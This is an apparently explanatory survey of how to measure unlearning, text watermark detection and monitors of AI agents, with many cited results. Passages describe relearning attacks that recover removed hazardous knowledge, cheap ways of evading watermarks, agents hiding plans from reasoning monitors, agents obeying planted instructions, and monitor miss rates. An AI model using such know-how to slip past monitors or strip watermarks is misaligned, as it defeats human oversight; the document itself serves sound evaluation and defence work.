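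How well a method forgets a record can also depend on the other records in the forget set. When GA+ had to forget only highly memorised images, the TPR was 6%, compared with 22.75% for the mixture. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when a method processes images in batches, the easy ones dilute the changes that the hard ones need. But a related method, NegGrad+, leaked slightly less with the mixture. An evaluator should at least describe the forget set and report results separately for its most memorised records.

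Naderloui and colleagues also distinguish privacy leakage from efficacy. Leakage is what an attacker can learn from the released model about who was in the training data. Efficacy is how closely the unlearned model's treatment of a forgotten image matches a retrained model's. The table gives averages over ten runs for Scrub and ℓ1-sparse, which deletes the smallest weights and then briefly retrains the model.

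| Method | TPR at FPR 1%, leakage | TPR at FPR 1%, unlearned or retrained? |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1.4% | 23.3% |
| Scrub | 11.8% | 8.8% |

ℓ1-sparse is better on leakage and worse on efficacy. One reason may be that it damages more than it should. In another test, its accuracy on highly memorised images that were supposed to stay in the model was 45%, compared with 96% for a retrained model. A person who only wants to hide that a photograph was ever in the data would prefer ℓ1-sparse, while an auditor checking whether unlearning was equivalent to retraining would prefer Scrub.

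### Choosing what to compare the model with

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that retraining, the ideal method, doesn't always get the best score under membership inference. If the forgotten images are easier to classify than the unused ones, an attacker can tell the two groups apart even though the retrained model has seen neither. They therefore average the attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) over all the ways of dividing the data, so that each image is in the forgotten group as often as in the unused one. The average is exactly zero for a retrained model.

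This gives the scale a proper zero, but the advantage has the same weakness as accuracy.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A method passes only if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the unlearned model from a retrained "mirror" model. All the published methods they tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier failed. But a pass-or-fail standard doesn't distinguish a slight difference from a serious leak, and even honest retraining can fail this kind of test.

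In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) show this with a small classifier that had to forget ten images. They retrained it without those images, then did the same with half as many training steps or a different batch size (the number of examples processed at a time). Neither variant had seen the ten images, so neither had anything to forget. A standard two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of models differ, still rejected both variants as different from the first retrained models.

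Ribero and colleagues propose a three-sample test that adds the original model as a second point of comparison. It starts from the assumption that

distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original)

and declares the unlearning ineffective only if the data contradict this. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test rejected a method. The two-sample test allowed for differences up to ε = 0.1.

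| How the model was made | Rejected by two-sample test | Rejected by three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, half the steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, different batch size | 40% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels for the forgotten images | 0% | 0% |

The two tests disagree about four of the six models. Pruning, which deletes part of the network, and selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the forgotten data, nearly always pass the first test and always fail the second. (Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the methods, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them.)

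The three-sample test treats honest retraining correctly, but it is too easy to pass. A model that has moved just over halfway from the original to the retrained one would pass, even with much of the forgotten data's influence intact. A test with too few samples would pass almost any model. The three-sample test also gives a pass or fail result without error rates, so a person can't use it to learn how likely an attacker is to identify their record.

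An evaluator could combine the two approaches by plotting three error tradeoff curves, comparing the standard retrained model with the unlearned model, a model retrained with slightly different settings, and the original model. If the unlearned model's curve is at least as high as the differently retrained model's, the tested attacks can distinguish the unlearned model from the standard retrained model no better than they can detect an ordinary variation in training. If the unlearned model's curve is close to the original model's, the unlearning method has achieved little.

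### Relearning curves for dangerous capabilities

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon cares whether the removed knowledge can be recovered, not whether the model resembles a retrained one. If the developer has published the weights, that person can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small amount of relevant text. An evaluator can measure how much work this takes with a relearning curve, which plots the recovered capability against the number of fine-tuning steps or examples. It is an effort curve like those for repeated jailbreak attempts.

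Many of these experiments use WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions meant as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, after applying gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to do badly on a chosen topic.

| Stage | Score on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.8% |
| Right after unlearning | 38.9% |
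| After 25 steps of fine-tuning | 61.0% |
| After 100 steps | 64.5% |

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains that a low score right after unlearning can mislead, because the method may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. An evaluation that ended at that point would have reported a fall of 26 points, but 25 training steps on 100 examples reversed 85% of it. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but the model still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

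Testing at only one later point can also make a method look more robust than it is. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one model seemed to resist relearning when the attacker had ten examples, with deceptive behaviour flagged in 2.2% and 3.3% of cases in two runs. With 25 examples, it was flagged in 88.3% of cases.

It is often more useful to read the curve the other way, to find how much training the attacker needs to reach a given level. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. They counted the tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text that each version of the model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model.

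| How biology was removed | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a few weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

The models trained on filtered data provide a baseline for the first figure. They had seen little biology, so they show roughly how much text a model needs to learn the subject almost from scratch. The RMU model needed about a seventh of that, which suggests that it retained most of its knowledge. A relearning curve therefore needs a baseline too, ideally from a model that never learned the topic.

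*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with much larger models of 6.9 billion weights. At release, models trained on filtered data scored about as well as models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as the alternatives. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

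Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing papers, because one step can process a few examples or tens of thousands of tokens. Readers can better judge how much of an obstacle unlearning poses to an attacker if the evaluator also reports the number of examples, the number of tokens and the computing time.

### What else a relearning curve needs

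A broken model also has a flat relearning curve. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two of them, made with RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. The evaluator should report general ability alongside the relearning curve, just as a jailbreak evaluation should report refusals of legitimate requests.

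The scores on the vertical axis can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 38.9% for Qwen3-8B right after unlearning. So part of a rise in score during fine-tuning could come from the model learning such shortcuts instead of recovering biology knowledge. To limit this, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

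The result also depends on the attacker's data and skill. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attacks using the forgotten examples were strong, while those using indirect substitutes recovered far less. After ten passes through the strongest attack data, recovery scores were 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for the paper's own method, which also had the lowest score at every other training length tested. Its curve therefore dominates the other two for that attack, but all three models had recovered a great deal by the end.

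Tuning the attack can erase such differences. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently undoes leading methods within dozens of steps, and that nobody has yet compared all the types of defence thoroughly. A curve from an attack with default settings may reflect those settings more than the model, so the evaluator should state how much she tuned the attack.

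Filtering is also vulnerable to better attacks. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They rewrote each model's weights in a form that produces the same answers, which took little compute. When they then fine-tuned the models, the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse. These runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000. But they do show that recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a measure of how much information remains in a model can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. A guarantee would have to cover the fastest attack in a clearly defined family.

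Fine-tuning is also not the only way to restore a capability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as a search tool might provide. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. A relearning curve measured without these passages therefore overstates how well protected a model is if it can search the web.

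### Which curve for which aim

An evaluation of data removal should report an error tradeoff curve against retrained models, with separate results for the most exposed records. An evaluation of capability removal should report a relearning curve against a model that never learned the topic.

| | Data removal | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | FPR | Examples, tokens or computing time |
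| Vertical axis | FNR | Recovered capability |
| Reference | Models retrained without the data, including ordinary variations | A model that never learned the topic |
| Report alongside | Make-up of the forget set, number of models, accuracy on other data | General ability, attack data and tuning, results with outside information |

Relearning can still provide evidence about data removal. If an unlearned model relearns the deleted records much faster than a model retrained without them, it has kept traces of those records. Slow relearning is weaker evidence of success, because an attacker may be able to recognise a deleted record from the model's confidence without further training.

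## What does a watermark detector's accuracy depend on?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but someone with a secret key can test for it. At most points in a text, the model has several suitable words and picks one at random. With a watermark, the key influences that choice, and the detector later checks whether the text fits the key better than it would by chance. Watermarked texts are the positive cases, and texts by humans or other models are the negative ones.

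A watermark's designer can calculate the FPR in advance because she chose the randomness, like a data holder who adds noise. The FNR is harder to predict because it depends on what the model writes and on what people do to the text afterwards. An evaluator of unlearning has to estimate both error rates from experiments.

### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a popular method with four steps. (It works on tokens, but the examples here treat each token as a word.)

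1. Before the model picks a word, a program uses the key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green word and then picks as usual. The bonus hardly matters if one word is almost certain, but it often decides between words that are about equally likely.
3. The detector, which needs the key but not the model, recreates the lists and counts the green words in the text.
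4. It compares the count with what chance would produce.

If a share γ of words is green by chance, and a text of T words contains G green ones, the detector's score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A human writer doesn't know the lists, so the score z of a human text should follow a standard normal distribution. The detector flags a text if z is above a threshold.

Suppose half of all words are green by chance and 70% are green in watermarked text. A human text of 100 words then has 50 green words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is z = 2.33, or about 61.6 green words. Watermarked texts average 70 green words with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the detector catches 97% of them. For an FPR of 0.001%, the cutoff rises to 71.3 green words, which is more than the average watermarked text contains, and the detector catches only 39%. The normal approximation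 gives these TPRs at other lengths:

| Words | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 39% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 84% | 39% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.7% | 94% |
| 400 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Length helps because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to T, while the random variation grows only with √T.

The stricter threshold matters when many people's work goes through the detector. A detector with an FPR of 1% wrongly flags about 10,000 of every million human-written essays, compared with about ten at 0.001%. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that OpenAI had a similar concern about its unreleased detector, because the FPR was low for individual texts but still mattered for large volumes.

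Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their method on about 500 texts of 200 tokens with a threshold of z = 4, which has a nominal FPR of 0.003%. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts and missed 1.6%, but they had calculated a miss rate of about one in two million for a text of average predictability. The difference came mainly from predictable texts, where the model had few real choices and the bonus rarely changed anything. The detector caught all 375 of the least predictable texts, so it must have missed about 6% of the other 125.

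### How low can the miss rate go?

Detectors can use tests other than counting green words. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for every candidate word. The model tends to pick words with high numbers, using a rule that leaves each word's overall probability unchanged. The detector adds up −ln(1 − U) for the words in the text.

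If the detector had the model's probability for each word, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would identify the best test. But it usually has neither these probabilities nor the prompt. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses scores like Aaronson's, whose distribution for human text is the same whatever the text contains. This fixes the FPR. The paper compares detection rules by how fast the FNR shrinks as the text gets longer, in the worst case over a range of possible word probabilities. Aaronson's sum is not the best rule by this measure, and the rule the paper derives sometimes catches more watermarked texts in its experiments. A high FNR can therefore be partly due to the detection rule, even when the watermark is strong.

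No rule can go below a certain limit, though. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, require the FPR to be at most α for every possible human text. Any given text x might have come from a human, so the detector may flag it for at most a share α of the possible random draws. Suppose the model writes x with probability Q(x), and the watermark leaves these probabilities unchanged. The chance that the model writes x and the detector catches it is then at most α, and the detector must miss the rest. Adding this up over all texts gives

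lowest FNR = Σ max{0, Q(x) − α}

For example, a model might give the same short answer to a factual question 40% of the time and spread the other 60% over many wordings that each have a probability below 1%. If the watermark leaves these probabilities unchanged, any detector with an FPR of 1% must miss at least 39% of the model's answers. If the developer allows the watermark to move ten percentage points of probability between answers, this minimum falls to 29%.

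The limit falls to zero quickly as the model gets more choices. Seventeen choices between two equally likely words produce 131,072 possible texts, each with a probability below 0.001%, so the limit at that FPR is zero. The detector in the worked example needs a few hundred words to get close to that limit. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, point out that their optimal schemes treat the whole text as a single choice, while a real model writes one word at a time. They also show that designing the shared randomness specially doesn't lower the limit, but does allow a simpler detector to reach it without needing the model's probabilities.

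Ramchandran, Jordan and colleagues (2023) calculated how much text a detector needs to keep its error rates small. The number of tokens grows in proportion to (1/h) × log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. When h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the detector needs roughly twenty times as much text.

### One key, many texts

The calculated FPR is an average over random keys, but a company typically uses one key for all its texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give the example of a watermark for which 90% of keys never flag human text and the rest flag 10% of it. Its average FPR is 1%, but a company that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag one human text in ten.

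Keys differ in their FPR because human texts share common phrases. If a key puts many of the words that usually follow "the" on the green list, nearly every English text scores higher. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) mentions a shift in the green share from 50% to 50.5%. By the normal approximation, this shift would raise an FPR of 1% to 2.2% for texts of 1,000 words and to 9.2% for texts of 10,000. Longer texts reduce misses, but with such a key they also produce more false alarms.

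Repetition within a text has a similar effect if the detector counts every repeat as new evidence. *ByteMark* (2026) found that counting all repeats raised the false positive rate from a nominal 2.28% to 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German text. Counting each repeated combination only once largely avoids this.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per watermark on 12 collections of unwatermarked text, using the first 1,000 tokens of each document. They called a key bad if its FPR was above 1.5% when the nominal rate was 1%. The table shows the share of bad keys on the worst collection for watermarks including OpenAI's textGrain and Google's SynthID, a version of which Anthropic uses for Claude.

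| Watermark | Bad keys, calculated threshold | Bad keys, threshold calibrated on web text | TPR, calculated threshold | TPR, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 14.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Gumbel-max | 14.7% | 25.9% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| textGrain | 4.5% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SynthID | – | 100% | – | – |

Calibrating a detector means setting each key's threshold from the scores of real unwatermarked texts. This worked well when the test texts came from the same source as the calibration texts. But when Dao and colleagues calibrated SynthID on web text and tested it on Python code, every key was bad, and the average key flagged over a third of the files. They had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report and couldn't confirm which detector Google uses, so the companies' own systems may do better or worse.

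For watermarks with a calculated FPR, they recommend a threshold with a nominal FPR of 0.0025%. If that is the average over keys, at most one key in 200 can be bad, meaning that its FPR is above 0.5%, because more bad keys would push the average above 0.0025%. The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false alarm with a good one then add up to at most 1%. No key was bad at this threshold. The threshold lowers TPR only slightly for texts of 1,000 tokens, but in the worked example with 100 words it would reduce TPR from 97% to 48%.

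The choice of key can also distort comparisons between watermarks. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) studies models that fill in a text in many places at once instead of writing from left to right. The researchers scored 600 unwatermarked texts with a rival method's detector, using 100 different keys. The threshold for an FPR of 1% ranged from 1.75 to 2.98, compared with 2.33 for a standard normal score. Some of that range is chance, since only about six texts lie above each threshold. The key the researchers had originally used to run the rival's code gave a threshold of 2.01, among the lowest fifth. Calibrating on that key alone would have made the rival's threshold unusually lenient and inflated its TPR, so they pooled the scores from all 100 keys.

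A few hundred texts are too few to confirm a very low false positive rate (FPR). *TANGO* (2026) found no false alarms in 500 texts at a threshold of z = 4, but its 95% confidence interval allows an FPR of up to 0.74%, over 200 times the nominal rate.

### Checking many users' keys

A company could give each user a separate key, so that a watermark also identifies who generated the text. The detector then has to try every key, and each key is another chance for human-written text to match by accident. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that false detections become uncontrollable when there are many keys or the text is short.

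If the tests are independent, N keys with an FPR of α each give a combined FPR of 1 − (1 − α)^N, the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. At 0.001% per key, the combined rate is 1% for a thousand users and 63% for 100,000. To keep it at 1% for a million users, the company would have to lower the rate per key to one in 100 million. The detector in the worked example would then catch only 4% of watermarked 100-word texts, but still more than 99% of watermarked 400-word texts.

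The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a school checks essays against the watermarks of ten AI companies. If each check has an FPR of 1%, the school would wrongly flag 9.6% of human-written essays.

Fu and Russell propose using some of the words for a general watermark and the rest for the user's key. The detector checks for the general watermark with a single test, so the number of users no longer affects that test's false positive rate (FPR). But this leaves fewer words for each watermark.

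### A curve for each amount of editing

Editing lowers the scores of watermarked texts but doesn't change how the detector treats human ones. In the green-list method, each word's list depends on the previous word, so a position keeps its signal only if neither word changes. If someone replaces each word with probability 29%, about half the positions keep their signal, and the green share falls from 70% to about 60%. The table shows the effect on a 400-word text.

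| Words replaced | Green share | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13% | 65% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 29% | 60% | 96% | 82% | 39% |
| 50% | 55% | 37% | 14% | 1% |
| All | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Each row comes from a different tradeoff curve, and the last row's curve is that of blind guessing. An evaluator therefore needs a separate curve for each level of attacker effort. She should also record how much the edits damage the text, because an attacker who has to ruin an essay to remove its watermark has gained little.

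The designer can make each list depend on the previous four words instead of one. Dao and colleagues found that this removed all the bad keys on ordinary web text and most of them on code. But a position then keeps its signal only if five words in a row survive. If 29% of words were replaced, only 18% of positions would keep their signal, compared with 50% when each list depends on one word. Using four words therefore makes the FPR more reliable but the watermark easier to remove.

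A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, model editing as reducing the share of words that still carry the watermark. When the model has plenty of words to choose from, detection requires that share to stay above roughly 1/√n in a text of n words, which is 10% for 100 words and 1% for 10,000. The required share is higher for more predictable text, and it rises more for textGrain than for Gumbel-max. If the most likely word has a probability of about 90% at each position, the required share at 10,000 words is roughly 10% for textGrain and 3% for Gumbel-max. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these figures show only how the requirement scales.

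Counting replaced words doesn't capture every kind of attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's earlier detector worked well against paraphrasing but poorly against translation, rewriting by another AI model, and inserting special characters between words and then removing them. The last method takes almost no effort and leaves the text intact, and OpenAI called such evasion trivial.

Recent studies directly test rewriting by language models. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark that puts the signal in the meaning of short passages instead of in individual words. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite watermarked answers in several ways. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 1% for one model and one set of questions.

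| Watermark | Unedited | Rewritten by sentence | Expanded | Paraphrased as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenMark | 100% | 86.0% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| DGMark | 100% | 47.3% | 18.3% | 36.0% |
| UMR | 100% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| PatternMark | 100% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 23.7% |
| DLM-KGW (green lists) | 99.8% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 11.8% |

The results for unedited text don't show these differences. DGMark also does much better than UMR when the attacker rewrites each sentence, but much worse when the attacker expands each sentence. DenMark does best against every attack here, with similar text quality, but it takes about twelve times as long to generate text as an unwatermarked model.

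The developer can also move the whole family of curves by favouring green words more strongly, but this distorts the text more. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest distortion that produces a given surplus of green words in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*. The best solution for any one prompt is a constant bonus for green words, but the size of that bonus varies between prompts. A developer who uses the same bonus for every prompt will therefore get a stronger watermark on some than on others.

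### Is a TPR at a fixed FPR enough?

Watermark researchers commonly report the TPR at a fixed low FPR. As with membership inference, the resulting ranking can be the opposite of the ranking by AUC. When GPT-4o-mini expanded the answers in the last table, DGMark had a higher AUC than UMR (0.857 against 0.822), but at an FPR of 0.5% it caught 9.7% of the texts, compared with 22.3% for UMR.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the chosen false positive rate (FPR). On another set of questions, Ma and colleagues found that DGMark and PatternMark performed almost equally after rewriting at an FPR of 1%, but at an FPR of 5% DGMark scored 72.3% and PatternMark 63.0%.

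More importantly, even a full curve may average over very different texts. Suppose half of a test set is 200-word texts with a green share of 70%, and the other half is more predictable texts of the same length with a green share of 55%. At an FPR of 1%, the detector catches nearly all of the first group and 18% of the second, so the overall TPR of 59% is far from the rate for either group. As with LiRA, a Gaussian curve fitted to the average is also far off. It predicts a TPR of about 4% at an FPR of 0.001%, while the actual figure is 47%.

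Within either group, the Gaussian assumption works much better because the detector's score is a sum over many words. One TPR at a low FPR is therefore a reasonable summary, as μ is for a long DP-SGD training run. So for this kind of watermark, separate TPRs for different lengths, types of text and amounts of editing are more informative than one detailed curve for a mixed test set. Evaluations also need to use several keys and measure the FPR on the same types of text.

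Public descriptions of deployed watermarks can be much vaguer. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that detection works poorly on short texts, that code and factual passages carry less of the watermark, and that light editing probably won't remove it completely, but it gives no error rates for these cases. It also says that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, so even a detector with an FPR of zero couldn't prove that a student hadn't written the first draft.

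## Which numbers describe a monitor of AI behaviour?

A monitor checks what an AI system does while it works and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Nobody designs the randomness in an agent's behaviour the way a watermark's designer does for text, so a developer has to measure both how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems. An agent may also take hundreds of actions in one task, and the monitor could raise a false alarm on any of them.

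### What monitors read

Some monitors are language models that read a record of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks a programming agent's riskier commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. A first pass quickly decides whether to flag a command, and a second pass reasons at length about flagged commands.

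| Passes used | FPR on ordinary actions | FNR on actions that went beyond the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% |

Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They can catch an agent that reveals a bad plan in its reasoning even if its actions look harmless. If an agent hides its plan and then does something forbidden, an action monitor can catch it.

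A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so reading them adds almost no time. All three kinds of monitor produce a score or a verdict, so the same two error rates describe them.

### Review capacity sets the false positive rate

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 runs a day, nearly all of them harmless. Four reviewers who need ten minutes per alarm can check about 190 alarms in an eight-hour day. The company can therefore handle a false positive rate (FPR) of at most about 1%, so the monitor's performance at an FPR of 10% or 50% doesn't matter to it.

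Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show how AUC relates to such a budget. Suppose reviewers check the most suspicious share m of all cases, and let π be the share of cases that are bad. The share of bad cases they catch, averaged over every m from 0 to 1, is

π / 2 + (1 − π) × AUC

When bad cases are rare, this average is almost the same as the AUC. An AUC therefore gives as much weight to a company that reviews 80% of its cases as to one that reviews 5%.

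Their experiments used language models that solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. One score was the probability the model assigned to the verdict "yes, this is correct", and the other came from a probe on the activations behind that verdict. For one model on school mathematics, the two scores' AUCs were too close to separate, but with 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across six combinations of model and dataset, its lead ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. These experiments measured the detection of wrong answers, not misbehaviour, but the same review-budget calculation applies to both.

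Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

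The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Someone who sees only a monitor's alarms might also pay more attention than someone who sees every routine command. But if a monitor has a TPR of 80% and its reviewer recognises only half of the incidents it flags, together they stop 40% of all incidents. A threshold that produces more alarms could reduce the number of incidents stopped if the extra alarms make reviewers careless.

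### When a lower AUC comes with better detection

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests whether probes that rank cases well also make good alarms. It covers four prediction tasks and compares monitors that use visible text, activations or both. For each task, the study fitted the monitors on one set of cases, then used a separate set of harmless cases to choose thresholds that would keep the FPR at or below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. It applied these thresholds unchanged to the test cases. The table gives the results for monitors that use both text and activations.

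| What the monitor predicts | AUC | TPR, 5% limit | TPR, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's message is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The web agent had too few harmless cases for any threshold to qualify. No monitor reached the study's target of 80% detection at both false positive rate limits. With planted instructions, the false positive rate on the test cases was 20%, which exceeded the 10% limit.

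Activations did help in the first two tasks. For high-stakes messages, adding them to the text raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but the TPR at the 5% limit rose from 38% to 64%.

The refusal monitor that uses only activations is the one from the first section whose AUC fell while its detection rose. The study retrained it to rank cases well at FPRs up to 10%, regardless of its performance on the rest of the curve.

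| Refusal monitor, 10% limit | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Retrained | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The retrained monitor has lower error rates of both kinds at its alarm threshold. Since its AUC is lower, it must be worse elsewhere on the curve, so the two monitors' curves cross. A developer who chose by AUC would have kept the original monitor.

But this is only weak evidence for the training method. The change was tried after the test results had already been seen. A separate version for the 5% limit lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. About a fifth of the requests in the test set also appeared in the original training data, although the main comparisons between text and activations held up without them. The monitor also predicts refusals, which developers usually want when a request is harmful.

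### Monitors that only answer yes or no

A monitor that gives only a verdict has no threshold to adjust. This was true of the 22 language models in AutoMonitor-Bench, where, as the first section described, models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of the models. Each cell in the table gives the FNR, then the FPR.

| Model | Verdict only | Must quote evidence | Sees labelled examples first |
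|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

They conclude that prompting mainly moves the operating point. That fits most of the table. Asking for evidence gave three of the models fewer misses but more false alarms. Qwen3-14B is an exception, since the same request reduced both error rates.

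The lowest FPR in the table is 29%, far above what the four reviewers in the earlier example could handle. The rate on ordinary traffic may be lower, because the benchmark's harmless samples come from the same kind of task as the bad ones, often under the same pressure to cheat.

The averages also combine very different kinds of misbehaviour. With the verdict-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations, with an FPR of 47%. It missed 33% of the cases where a model gave in to a misleading hint, with an FPR of 21%. Its overall miss rate of 17% and FPR of 41% don't accurately describe its performance on either category.

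### Choosing between two audits

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compares two ways of monitoring agents that do office tasks. In the full audit, a language model examines every action together with what the agent did before it. In the gated audit, rules that need little computation first select which actions to examine. Both audits flag a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. The test had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

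| Audit | TPR | FPR | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Gated | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

Neither dominates. By the expected cost formula from the first section, and leaving out the cost of computing, the full audit is better when the misses it avoids outweigh the false alarms it adds:

π × C_miss × (0.815 − 0.728) > (1 − π) × C_alarm × (0.118 − 0.059)

Dividing both sides by (1 − π) × C_alarm × 0.087 gives

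[π / (1 − π)] × [C_miss / C_alarm] > 0.059 / 0.087 ≈ 0.68

The left side is the odds that a run is unsafe, multiplied by the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If half of all runs are unsafe, the full audit is better even when a miss is only as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are unsafe, the full audit is better only when a miss is more than 67 times as bad as a false alarm, and if 0.1% are unsafe, more than 680 times as bad.

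By the same calculation, neither audit is worth using when the cost-weighted odds are below about 0.08 or above about 4.8. Below that range, the gated audit's false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents, so the operator would do better without a monitor. Above it, the operator would do better to flag every run than to use the full audit, which misses 18.5% of the unsafe ones.

The cost of compute raises the break-even point. If 1% of runs are unsafe, the full audit catches one more unsafe run for about every 1,160 runs. For each extra catch, the operator handles 67 more false alarms and pays for about 38 million more tokens.

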